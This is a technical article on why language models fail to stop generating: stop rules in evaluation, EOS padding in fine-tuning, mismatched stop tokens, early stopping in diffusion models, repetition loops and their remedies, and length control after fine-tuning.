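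Evaluators still have to guard against models that keep writing after they answer. *PAIR* (2026), which proposes a faster way to run language models, asks the model to write "Final Answer:" before its answer. The software then stops the model when it detects what the paper calls a "post-answer ramble boundary", or once the model has written 24 words after "Final Answer:".

A stop rule that fires too early can do more damage than overrun. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test whose software stopped at the first line break. Qwen3.6 wrote a line break in its reasoning before it reached an answer, so every output was empty and it scored 0.0%. Without the stop rule it scored 85.9%. It is also easy to write a stop rule that misses line breaks. In lm-evaluation-harness configuration files, a line break written in single quotes is read as a backslash followed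 by the letter n, according to the tool's *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* page, so the software stops only at those two characters.

A length limit has the same trade-off, because a limit short enough to prevent most overrun can cut off the reasoning that a correct answer needs. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with different limits. A 256-token limit cut off 59.2% of the outputs, and the model scored 51.55%. A 1,024-token limit cut off 0.2%, and the model scored 93.18%.

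Another option is to let the model run on and extract the answer afterwards. Verma applied three extraction rules to the same outputs and got scores of 54.59%, 87.87% and 90.37%. The best rule took the last number in the output. That worked for this model, but it would work poorly for a base model that writes another question and answers it, because the last number would then be the answer to the added question.

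Scoring the probabilities of the listed options avoids overrun because the model writes nothing, but it can give misleadingly low scores. In Verma's test of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, one model scored 77.20% when it wrote its answers and 75.80% when the software compared option probabilities after a plain prompt with five examples. The same model scored 21.10% when the software read the probabilities of the answer letters immediately after a chat template, because the template didn't reliably put the answer letter at that position.

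## Fine-tuned models that go on to write the user's next question

SFT can teach a model to answer without teaching it to stop. A user on the Hugging Face thread *Model keeps generating multiple rounds of conversation* posted output in which an instruction-tuned model wrote a greeting and then continued both sides of the conversation. It wrote a "User" line asking for help with homework, an "Assistant" reply, a second request about maths, advice on solving equations, and another "User" label. Several other people had the same problem, and nobody on the thread established the cause.

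A fine-tuned model may write the user's next question because it hasn't learned to produce an ending token, or because it produces one but the software is set to stop at a different one. Users often can't tell which fault they have, because most software removes special tokens before displaying the text.

### Padding that hides the end of the answer

Training software processes several examples at once in a rectangular array, so it fills the shorter examples to the length of the longest with a *padding token*, which has no content and normally doesn't count towards the loss. Many base models come without a padding token, and a common shortcut is to also use EOS for padding.

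The trouble starts when the software builds the loss mask. Some programs find the padding by its ID number and give every token with that ID a mask value of 0. The EOS at the end of the real answer has the same ID, so it gets a 0 too. Suppose the answer is "Lima." and the longest example in the batch needs two more positions:

| | "Lima" | "." | EOS that ends the answer | EOS as padding | EOS as padding |
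|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask built from ID numbers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the third token in the example trained the model to stop. Without it, no loss term raises the score of EOS, and every remaining term lowers it slightly, as in the Baidu run. The problem doesn't show up in the training loss, because the loss is averaged only over the tokens it includes, and the model improves on those.

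A forum answer in *How to set the Pad Token for meta-llama/Llama-3 Models* warns that a model trained this way will never learn when to stop. "Never" is a little strong, because a base model that learned to end documents with EOS may still do so sometimes after a short SFT run, even though the SFT examples don't teach it to.

In January 2024, a programmer fine-tuned Llama 2 to copy messages while replacing personal details, such as addresses, with labels. Such a copy has an obvious end, but the model kept writing to the length limit. The programmer removed a line in the training code that set the padding token to EOS, and also removed a duplicated token at the start of each example. Training worked only after both changes. With one or neither, the model wrote endlessly or the loss dropped to zero after a few batches. The padding fault would explain the endless text, but the case isn't a clean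 test of that explanation because training also required the other change.

In *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling*, Dukić, Glavaš and Šnajder (2025) trained five models to label names and other phrases in sentences. To avoid the fault, they padded with a reserved token, or with the unknown-word token for Llama 2 and Mistral, and kept the final EOS in the loss. Software can also build the mask from the length of each example instead of from token IDs. Even including all the EOS padding in the loss would do little harm in a model that writes from left to right. The model would learn that EOS follows EOS, but generation stops at the first one.

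If a fine-tuned model doesn't stop after its answer, pretraining largely determines what it writes next, because SFT data made up of single questions and answers contains no text after the answer. After a "User" line and an "Assistant" line, the most likely continuation is another "User" line, just as a base model continues a list of questions with another question.

### Software that waits for a different token

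When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, the instruction-tuned models had learned to end their replies, but the software often kept generating text. Their chat template closed each turn with a turn-end token, while the generation settings listed only EOS. abhi-db explained in *Update generation_config.json* that the model therefore kept writing after it had finished its reply. AswanthCManoj (2024) proposed a change in *eos token fix* on 19 April. omarkilani, signing for the chip company Groq, asked Meta to put both tokens in the settings, and Meta replied that it had done so.

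*Not stopping after first generation* contains an output with the special tokens left in. The model wrote a farewell ending in "Take care!" and produced its turn-end token correctly. It then repeatedly opened a new turn, wrote "You too!" and another farewell, and closed the turn. All the new turns had the assistant's label, although "You too!" reads like the other person's reply. In another thread about Llama 3, *Update needed to stop infinite generation*, a user complained that the model had added a disclaimer saying the text was "not a real conversation".

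The first fix was to name both stop tokens in every call to the model, as the sample code in Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* does. Correcting *generation_config.json* made this unnecessary. Hugging Face's Transformers library stores information about ending tokens in three files, but Forgather explains that only this one normally controls when generation stops. Developers who add chat markers to a base model often update the other two files and leave the old token in this one. Correcting it takes a minute and needs no retraining, because training doesn't use the file. Llama 3's file now lists three stop tokens, which mark the end of a text, a message and a turn.

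Some users still had endless outputs after Meta's correction. One fixed this by loading the tokenizer from another copy of the model. That is odd if Forgather's account applies, since the library's generation function doesn't read the tokenizer's ending token. This user may have been running different software, or the new copy may have changed something else.

Printing the model's raw output can distinguish the two faults. If a turn-end token follows each answer, as in the Llama 3 farewells, the model has learned to stop and the list of stop tokens is wrong. If there is no ending token, the problem is more likely to be in the training data or the loss mask. The homework conversation could have either fault, because the post shows only ordinary text and plain labels.

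### Why LIMA had its own turn-end token

Using EOS for everything would make this mismatch less likely, but EOS already has a meaning by the time SFT begins. Zhou and colleagues gave that reason for LIMA's separate token, but they don't say which meaning they had in mind. They probably meant the end of a document, after which the next text is usually unrelated. In a conversation, the next turn depends heavily on earlier ones, so a model that treated a turn-end token as a document break might ignore context it needs.

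Zhou and colleagues put the new token after every utterance, the user's as well as the assistant's, so it also separated the speakers. But a new token starts with no useful training, and LIMA had to learn it from 1,000 examples. The researchers selected their models from between the 5th and 10th pass over those examples, so the final model had trained on the end of a response at most 5,000 to 10,000 times.

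Some of those responses may have lacked an ending. Zhou and colleagues trimmed texts longer than 2,048 tokens, and the wikiHow articles average 1,811, so a fair number probably exceeded the limit. Trimming usually removes the end of a text, and if it did so here, it also removed the turn-end token.

### Too much padding and answers that end too soon

LLaDA, a model from Renmin University and Ant Group, developed the opposite fault. It is a *diffusion language model*, which starts with a fixed number of blank positions and fills them in over many steps, in any order rather than left to right, using everything already filled in on both sides. It therefore needs a way to leave positions unused when the answer is short.

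In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaDA on 4.5 million prompt-response pairs. They padded the responses in each batch to equal length with EOS tokens and counted the padding towards the loss, to teach the model to control the length of its answers. However, the training data then contained so many EOS tokens that the model produced far too many of them when the software filled in its most confident predictions first.

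The table gives their accuracy on GSM8K, in percent, with 512 positions. In the last row, the software completed each block of 32 positions before starting the next.

| Order of filling in | Base model | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.3 | 72.0 |
| Most confident first | 64.7 | 12.9 |
| Most confident first, block by block | 64.4 | 73.8 |

The base model was trained without EOS padding, and its score improved when the most confident predictions were filled in first. After SFT, the same method drastically lowered its score. The other two rows show that the model could still do the mathematics.

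Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found in *Rainbow Padding* that LLaDA gave shorter answers when it had more positions to fill. When asked for a recursive factorial function in Python, it wrote a complete function with 128 positions. With 1,024, it wrote "Sure," and filled the rest with EOS tokens. Nie and colleagues had reported that the number of positions hardly affected LLaDA's score, but they had generated the answers block by block, which prevents the model from filling the end of an answer before the beginning is complete.

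Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *VoidPadding*, worked out how the fault spreads. Let *F*(*m*) be the share of training responses with at most *m* tokens. Position *i* contains EOS if the response has at most *i* − 1 tokens, so a model that has seen only the blank positions should give EOS a probability of about *F*(*i* − 1) there. They trained a LLaDA base model with EOS padding to test this, and its probabilities closely matched the lengths of the training responses. EOS is therefore most certain at the far end, where the software fills it in first. Once every position from *r* onwards contains EOS, the probability at an earlier position becomes

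$$P(\text{EOS at } i \mid \text{EOS from } r \text{ onwards}) = \frac{F(i-1)}{F(r-1)}$$

Suppose that every response length from 1 to 400 tokens is equally common, so that *F*(*m*) is *m*/400. Position 400 then contains EOS in 399 cases out of 400, so the software fills in EOS there. EOS is then almost as certain at position 399, and the software keeps filling it in towards the beginning. When EOS has reached position 101, its probability at position 100 is still 99%, and when it has reached position 11, its probability at position 10 is 90%. Each step is a sensible guess, since a response known to have at most 100 tokens probably has at most 99. But together the steps leave almost no room for an answer, although the average training response had about 200 tokens.

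The calculation ignores the question, which should give a real model some information about the answer's length. But an intervention by Liu, Fan and colleagues supports the general idea. They stopped LLaDA from using EOS tokens already in place when it predicted other positions. In the example they show, the far end of the output still filled up with EOS, but the spread stopped and the model solved the problem. They also banned EOS altogether on GSM8K, filling in all 512 positions as a single block. Accuracy rose from 28.43% to 70.66%, counting only the first answer in each output because the model could no longer stop and often repeated its reasoning and answer.

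To fix this, Kim and colleagues proposed using EOS only for the real end of the response and filling the remaining positions with seven different padding tokens in a fixed cycle, so that no single token becomes very probable. They fine-tuned LLaDA's base model with each kind of padding on the same 500,000 examples and tested it with 1,024 positions, without blocks. Lengths are the average number of tokens before the first EOS.

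| Benchmark | EOS padding: accuracy | EOS padding: length | Seven tokens: accuracy | Seven tokens: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.9% | 1.4 | 34.3% | 285.7 |
| GSM8K | 40.2% | 10.6 | 79.6% | 115.7 |
| HumanEval | 20.7% | 13.7 | 40.2% | 129.3 |

With one padding token instead of seven, GSM8K accuracy was 15.9%, even lower than with EOS padding, because the new token filled the far end of the answer's space in the same way. Liu, Fan and colleagues made one padding token work by preventing the model from generating it. The model still learned where padding belonged, but padding could no longer appear in the output and influence the rest. Their version of LLaDA stayed at about 78% on GSM8K regardless of block size. A model therefore doesn't need seven padding tokens if something else keeps padding from filling the answer's space.

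Other developers reduced the amount of padding that the model had to predict. In *BackPlay*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the model to predict only the first 16 EOS tokens after each response and left the others visible. They write that this cured the early stopping, but they give no comparison, and they also generated text in blocks of 32, which might have prevented most of it anyway. As a simpler precaution, *LLaDA-MoE* (2025) limited SFT examples to about 4,000 tokens, although the model could handle 8,000, because padding mostly short examples to the full length might have produced too many EOS tokens.

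A left-to-right model avoids this fault because it cannot see padding after the position it is predicting. However, carelessly masking EOS padding can make it generate endless text, while including that padding in the loss can make a model that sees later positions give empty answers.

### Asking a tuned model for the user's turn

The Llama 3 farewells raise the question of what a tuned model can write once it has closed its turn. In an ordinary chat nobody finds out, because the software stops. The usual loss mask for a conversation looks like this:

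| Part of the conversation | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|
| Marker that opens the user's turn | No |
| The user's question | No |
| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | Usually not |
| The answer | Yes |
| Turn-end token after the answer | Yes |
| Marker that opens the user's next turn | No |

At the end of an answer, SFT raises the score of the turn-end token and lowers the scores of all other tokens, including those that would begin another question. The position after the turn-end token has no loss term. SFT with this mask therefore makes a follow-up question unlikely directly after the answer, but it doesn't directly train the model against writing one after the turn has ended. It doesn't train the model to write the user's questions either. The model learned to do that in pretraining, where the loss covered all the text, including questions. SFT may still alter this ability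 indirectly, because the same parameters produce the predictions at every position.

*Magpie* (2024), by Xu and colleagues, shows that instruction-tuned models can still write plausible user queries. They gave Llama 3's instruction-tuned models only the beginning of the chat template, up to the point where the user's message would start. Each model continued with a user query, because that is what normally follows in a conversation. They then put the query into the template as the user's message, and the model answered it. The method needs no sample questions or list of topics. The queries vary because they are sampled, whereas greedy decoding would return the same query every time.

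Xu and colleagues collected 4 million queries with answers in this way and selected 300,000 of them. When they fine-tuned Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter base model on these, it performed about as well on some tests as Meta's instruction-tuned version, which Meta had made using around 10 million examples and preference tuning.

This is good evidence that the tuned models could write useful questions in large numbers. It is weaker evidence about the quality of a typical question, since Xu and colleagues kept only 7.5% of what they collected. The new model's success also depended on the answers, which Llama 3 wrote too. The experiment doesn't prove that the ability carried over from pretraining unchanged, because Meta may have included some user messages in the loss at some stage. Comparing the tuned models with the base model under the same template would help show what tuning added.

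The missing loss term may also explain the labels in the farewells. If the loss did include the marker that opens the assistant's turn, that marker would have been the only continuation of a turn-end token that SFT taught. The model might then have produced it even when the user's turn was next. This is a guess, but it would explain why the assistant wrote "You too!" to itself.

Later training can also make a model more likely to write user turns where they don't belong. It had this effect on the reasoning model in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, which often wrote a new user turn instead of an answer, rather than after one.

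## Repetition loops before and after fine-tuning

The Llama 3 farewells turned into a repetition loop because the software ignored the model's turn-end token. Base models also fall into loops without any such fault. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 the start of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 wrote that researchers from the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México had conducted the study, and then kept repeating the university's name.

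They had used *beam search*, which tracks several candidate texts at once (32 in this case) and looks for the one with the highest total probability. Greedy decoding does the same with a single candidate. With 64 or more candidates, GPT-2 stopped without writing anything. Every added token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so the most probable continuation can be an empty one. If the model has to write something, a loop keeps the total probability relatively high, because the repeated tokens soon have probabilities close to 1. Human writing contains many tokens with lower probabilities, so a search for the most probable text favors text unlike human writing.

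### How one repetition leads to the next

Holtzman and colleagues found that most phrases they tested, even ones sampled at random, became more probable each time they appeared. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in more detail in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then gave it texts in which one sentence appeared up to 100 times in a row. Some of the sentences came from Wikipedia, some came from books, and some were random tokens.

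The model assigns "oranges" a higher probability after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone, because "oranges" has already followed "I love" in the text. A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens, even in the random strings. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. They rose faster for sentences that were more probable initially. Greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences, so the model's own output is especially prone to repetition. People rarely repeat sentences this way, and only about 0.02% of the sentences in the Wikipedia data repeat the one before.

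To see how this traps a model, suppose it has just written "What is the capital of Chile? Santiago." It can repeat the question and answer, write a question about Bolivia, end the text, or do something else. This example treats each option as a single token and assumes that every copy adds 1 to the score of writing another. The starting probabilities are invented.

| Copies so far | Another copy | Bolivia | EOS |
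|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Greedy decoding writes another copy in every row, so the loop never ends. The score of EOS hasn't changed, but its probability has fallen from 0.20 to 0.004 because a competing score has risen. The loop depends on the copy's lead of 0.05 in the first row. If Bolivia had been slightly ahead there, the model would have moved on.

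Sampled text leaves the loop at the first step 70% of the time and reaches six copies only 11% of the time. Sampling helps much less later in the loop. If the probability of another copy levels off at its value in the last row, a sampled text will contain about 64 more copies on average before it leaves the loop.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed *nucleus sampling*, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 0.9. This removes the very improbable tokens that make unrestricted sampling incoherent, and it largely avoided loops in their tests. It helps by preventing loops from getting as far as the fifth row. From there onwards, another copy has a probability above 0.9, so the set contains nothing else and nucleus sampling repeats the text just as greedy decoding does.

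### Training data and copying circuits

Researchers disagreed about why models learn to do this. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) blamed the training objective, which they found leads models to give too much probability to repeats and common words. They added a term that lowers the probability of unwanted tokens. Xu and colleagues instead trained their model on artificially repeated sentences, with a loss that was lowest when each copy's probability was a fixed fraction of the previous copy's. Both methods reduced repetition, but this doesn't show what caused it.

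Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, argued that models learn it from repetition in the training data. Their measure, *rep-2*, is the share of two-token sequences in a text that repeat an earlier one:

$$\text{rep-2} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different two-token sequences}}{\text{number of two-token sequences}}$$

Researchers sorted the texts in each of five datasets by rep-2, a measure of how often two-word sequences repeat. They then divided each dataset into six parts with equal numbers of words and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. The models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and greedy decoding amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

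Repetitive texts may differ from others in more than repetition, such as in subject, so the researchers also ran an experiment on complete datasets. During training, they randomly hid repeated phrases from the network's *attention*, the mechanism that looks up earlier tokens. On Wikipedia text, this reduced the rep-2 of greedy outputs from 47.05% to 9.78%. Hiding the same number of random tokens reduced it only to 38.33%. Human text had a rep-2 of 3.56%.

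This also made the model worse at predicting real text. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better, rose from 21.98 to 28.26. This makes sense because repeating an earlier word is often correct. An article about a general will mention the general again, and when Li and colleagues hid the earlier mentions of such words from a normally trained model, it gave the words a noticeably lower probability.

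The other account attributes loops to the network's copying circuits. The best-known are *induction heads*, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that during a loop some attention heads attend almost entirely to the recent, repeated text. Its software detects a loop and deletes the repeated text from the model's stored context. On prompts built to cause loops, this cut the share of looping outputs by more than 90 percentage points under greedy decoding, which suggests that the network needs the repeated text in its context to continue the loop.

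Training data can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on the same text can behave differently. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) started 17 pretrained models from random pairs of tokens and repeatedly chose the most probable next token given only the last two. Pythia-160M ended up repeating a single token forever from 43% of the starts, compared with 5% for GPT-Neo-125M, which was trained on the same text. Larger models in the two families differed in the same way. The test is far from ordinary generation because the models see only two tokens at a time, and Vera Zúñiga reports that adding nine tokens of context can change the result.

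The two accounts are compatible. Some repetition in training text is worth copying, so the network learns to copy, and this same ability keeps a loop going. Li and colleagues' own experiment supports both accounts. They kept the words in the training data the same and changed only which earlier words the network could look up.

### The same model with and without fine-tuning

Li and colleagues tested Meta's OPT base models with greedy decoding and found that repetition dropped sharply as model size increased to 6.7 billion parameters, but the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on different datasets. One was Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and responses, and they made another by recasting Wikipedia articles in the same format.

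| Fine-tuning data | rep-2 of the data | rep-2 of the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 47.79% |
| Alpaca | 5.54% | 15.08% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia | 9.67% | 41.63% |
| Wikipedia | 10.31% | 54.10% |

SFT on Alpaca removed about two thirds of the repetition, while SFT on the Wikipedia set added some. Training on instructions and responses is therefore not enough to end loops, and the content of the responses matters a great deal.

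Li and colleagues conclude that Alpaca helped because it contains little repetition. But Alpaca's responses are also mostly short, and rep-2 depends heavily on when a model stops. For example, a 40-token answer that repeats nothing, followed by 16 copies of a ten-token phrase, contains 199 two-token sequences, of which 50 are different, so its rep-2 is 75%. If the model stops after the answer, its rep-2 is zero, even if it would have looped just as badly had it continued.

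SFT could reduce loops in at least three ways, and each would change a different part of the table about Chile:

- Cleaner data could weaken the habit of copying, so that each copy adds less than 1 to the score of the next.
- An earlier stop could end the text before a loop begins. If SFT raised the score of EOS enough to put it ahead of another copy in the first row, greedy decoding would stop there.
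- The model could become less likely to enter a loop because it has something better to write, such as the question about Bolivia.

Tuned models often repeat themselves when something prevents them from ending, which is some evidence for the earlier stop. The Llama 3 farewells are one example. Another is the reasoning model in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, which kept marking final answers when it couldn't stop. SFT evidently hadn't removed these models' tendency to copy. But a model that has finished its answer and can't stop is in an unusual situation, so these examples are only weak evidence about loops that begin in the middle of an answer.

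Fine-tuning on Alpaca doesn't always help. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) pruned Llama models, removing parts of the network to make them smaller, and then fine-tuned them on Alpaca. Each model continued the first 50 tokens of a Wikipedia text for 200 more. Under greedy decoding, about 63% of the pruned models' outputs consisted mostly of one repeated phrase, compared with 26.6% for the unpruned model. Under nucleus sampling (p = 0.9), the figures were 12.4% to 15.4% for the pruned models and 5.9% for the unpruned one. Pruning probably caused most of the damage, but clean SFT data didn't repair it. A Wikipedia text also gives a model fewer cues to stop than a question does, so stopping earlier would have helped less here.

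To separate the three effects, one could repeat Xu and colleagues' measurement on a base model and its fine-tuned version. If each repetition raised the probability of the next by the same amount in both models, SFT would not have changed the tendency to copy. Banning EOS in both models would then show how many loops the tuned model avoids only by stopping.

### Reasoning models that loop

Fine-tuning can also produce models that loop often. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave the models problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. They collected 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens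 per response. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

Many of these models are *students*, trained by SFT on the outputs of another model, their *teacher*. The table gives loop rates at temperature 0 (greedy decoding).

| Model | Teacher | Looping responses |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
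| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | o3-mini, then reinforcement learning | 45% |

Within each family, larger models looped less. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would have looped just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a main cause of looping. The light reinforcement learning that turned Phi-4-reasoning into Phi-4-reasoning-plus hardly changed how often the model looped.

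Pipis and colleagues also tested four ordinary instruction-tuned models, lowering the threshold to 10 repeats because these models write shorter responses. Phi-4 and a Qwen2.5 model for mathematics barely looped. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct looped more, though still less than the corresponding reasoning models. The results show that SFT on reasoning can leave a model with far more loops than its instruction-tuned counterparts, but they can't show whether instruction tuning had reduced looping, because the study included no base models.

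The training data may again be part of the explanation. Reasoning texts often contain steps that can be repeated, such as restating a fact, going back a step or starting over. Pipis and colleagues propose that loops begin when such a step is easy to learn and the step that makes progress is hard to learn.

Suppose the teacher goes back a step with probability *p* and otherwise takes the correct next step. There are *n* possible next steps, each correct equally often, and the student can't tell which one is correct here. It has to use the same probabilities every time: *q₀* for going back and *qᵢ* for step *i*. Its average loss is

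$$L = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

The loss is lowest when *q₀* = *p* and every *qᵢ* = (1 − *p*)/*n*. If *p* is 0.3 and *n* is 5, the teacher makes progress 70% of the time, but the student assigns only 14% probability to each possible next step and 30% to going back. Greedy decoding therefore goes back every time.

They tested this with a small network trained to solve mazes. In each maze, the start led to a junction with five paths, one of which ended at the goal. In the training examples, a walker moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and otherwise returned to the start. The network learned to return but couldn't learn which path to take. Under greedy decoding, it mostly went back and forth between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in 5.48% of mazes, compared with 20% for choosing a path at random. When the paths were shorter,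 it learned which one to take and almost never looped.

Loops appeared even in an easier version where the walker chose a path at random, returned to the start if it was wrong, and tried again. The network should have given each path a probability of 0.2, but it gave some slightly more, and it tended to favour the same ones on its next visit to the junction. Under greedy decoding, these small differences led to loops, and the network reached the goal only 44.43% of the time. At higher temperatures, it succeeded about 99% of the time. Training on examples that slightly favoured untried paths raised accuracy under greedy decoding to 100%.

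Self-reinforcement then makes an existing loop harder to leave. In one version of the maze experiment, one training example in a thousand only went back and forth between the start and the junction. This barely affected the network's early choices, but after several returns to the start, the probability of another return rose towards 1. Without those examples, that probability stayed about the same. A very small amount of looping in the training data can therefore teach this effect. Pipis and colleagues later retrained the maze networks because they had not masked the padding tokens, but their main conclusions held.

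In one example, the student model OpenThinker3-1.5B was solving a problem about pairs of letters and kept repeating that each pair was in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text off where the final loop began and had both the student and its teacher continue it at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged the continuations and found a useful new idea in 34 of the teacher's 50 and in one of the student's. On another problem, they cut the text off after the student had repeated itself several times. The teacher, using greedy decoding, then fell into the same loop in all five attempts.

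Raising the temperature largely removed the loops, but it didn't teach the students the right steps, so they still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. In the maze with five long paths, a network whose training examples included some wrong turns averaged 67.4 tokens at temperature 1, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

Most models looped more on harder problems, as the explanation predicts. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of responses to hard problems and 13% of those to easy ones. The Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems, where they more often reached an answer. After presenting it, they often repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" endlessly. These loops also ran past the answer, so stopping there would have avoided them.

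### Changing two tokens

If a loop depends on a small lead at the start, a small change there should often prevent it. Lee and colleagues tested this on their unpruned Llama model. They generated 1,000 outputs, found where each loop began, replaced its first two tokens with others to which the model gave high probability, and let the model continue.

Under greedy decoding, the share of looping outputs fell from 26.6% to 10.8%, so about two fifths of the loops came back in some form. The new tokens must have caused the drop, because greedy decoding would otherwise have repeated the same loop. With sampling, the share fell from 5.9% to 0.7%, but some of those outputs would probably have avoided the loop on a second draw even without the new tokens.

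Lee and colleagues use this method to separate the chance of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. It isn't a practical repair, since the software has to detect a loop before it can tell where the loop began. Suppose an output counts as looping after 50 more steps inside the loop. If the chance of staying is 0.95 at each step, about 7.7% of the loops that start will last that long. If it is 0.90, only 0.5% will. Under sampling, a slightly higher chance of leaving at each step can therefore prevent most long loops. Greedy decoding involves no randomness, so it matters more to keep the model from entering a loop.

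### What repetition penalties cost

The usual remedy for repetition loops is a *repetition penalty*, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. It requires no training, and is one of three hand-written rules that researchers have used to make a base model follow instructions. But it also lowers the scores of the many tokens that ordinary text has to repeat.

Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked one of Google's Gemma 4 models to write a program in the language Rust. With a repetition penalty of 1.30, 22 of 30 programs ran to the length limit with increasingly broken code. The penalty on repeating the command "writeln!" led the model to write "writable!", which doesn't exist. The same penalty turned "I cannot help with that" into "I cannot help with thus". A penalty of 1.15 reduced repetition in several cases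 without damaging the code.

A stricter rule bans the model from writing any sequence of a certain length twice. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) compared this ban with a repetition penalty on instruction-tuned models from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A new token extended a copy of at least four earlier tokens at 12.4% of steps without any control, 8.3% with the penalty and 4.3% with the ban. On Llama-3-70B-Instruct, however, the ban lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on a test of general knowledge and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems whose worked solutions have to repeat numbers and phrases.

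The paper's own method, DRY, penalises a token only if it would continue a sequence that has already appeared. The penalty grows exponentially with the length of the copy, and line breaks and similar tokens interrupt the count so that DRY doesn't disrupt lists and speaker labels. DRY reduced the rate to 6.5% and left the 70-billion-parameter model's test scores about the same. Human raters preferred DRY's formatting in 64% of comparisons with the ordinary penalty, and the ordinary penalty's formatting in 8%. One of DRY's inventors is the paper's first author, but the result is plausible because a loop is a long copy, which DRY penalises heavily, while an ordinary penalty also applies to any word that occurs twice.

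Penalties also don't fix every kind of loop. In *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, Wang, Zou and Min (2025) found three kinds when they used a model with greedy decoding to explain the code of banking software. A penalty on tokens that had already appeared fixed only one of them. Preference tuning, which trained the model to prefer correct outputs over copies in which part of the text appeared 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, fixed all three.

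### Editing neurons

Lazaridis and colleagues tried to remove loops by changing the network itself. They asked four instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models for long lists, such as all 88 constellations or every episode of a television series. The smallest model got most of the first 47 constellations right and then gave "Volans" for the remaining 41. With the reasoning mode off, it looped in seven of eight attempts at this list. This resembles the maze, because repeating the last constellation is easier than recalling the next one.

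Researchers looked for neurons whose activity made the looping tokens more probable. In the smallest model, reversing the sign of one neuron's output removed all 13 loops in 128 test outputs, but they had chosen the neuron using those same prompts. On 96 new outputs, the edit removed five loops and caused three new ones, so the total only fell from six to four. Fewer outputs also ended by themselves.

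Other edits worked better: across the four models, the selected edits reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 new outputs, although most of the new prompts were rewordings of the old ones. The largest model needed changes to 1,062 neurons. In some cases, random edits of the same size worked about as well as the selected ones, and the neurons identified differed from loop to loop within the same model. These results don't support the idea that a single neuron causes loops.

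When allowed to write longer answers, the two larger models often corrected themselves endlessly instead. One wrote "I am looping" while trying to produce the title of an episode, then kept trying. The edit had made exact repetition less likely, but it couldn't help the model produce the correct title.

Lazaridis and colleagues also tried preference tuning on Qwen3.5-4B, using pairs of continuations from the points where loops began. Before this training, a detector found repetition in 181 of 400 outputs. Afterwards it found none, but 113 of those 181 outputs still ran to the length limit without finishing.

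## How fine-tuning sets the length of answers

Fine-tuned models usually write far less than base models, but a model can become much briefer without learning much about keeping to a requested length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from Meta and New York University, tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 802 prompts that each set a word limit. The base model wrote 1,935 words on average and exceeded the limit in 71.6% of its responses. After SFT on 3,200 examples and then preference tuning, the model wrote 202 words on average but still exceeded the limit in 58.1% of its responses.

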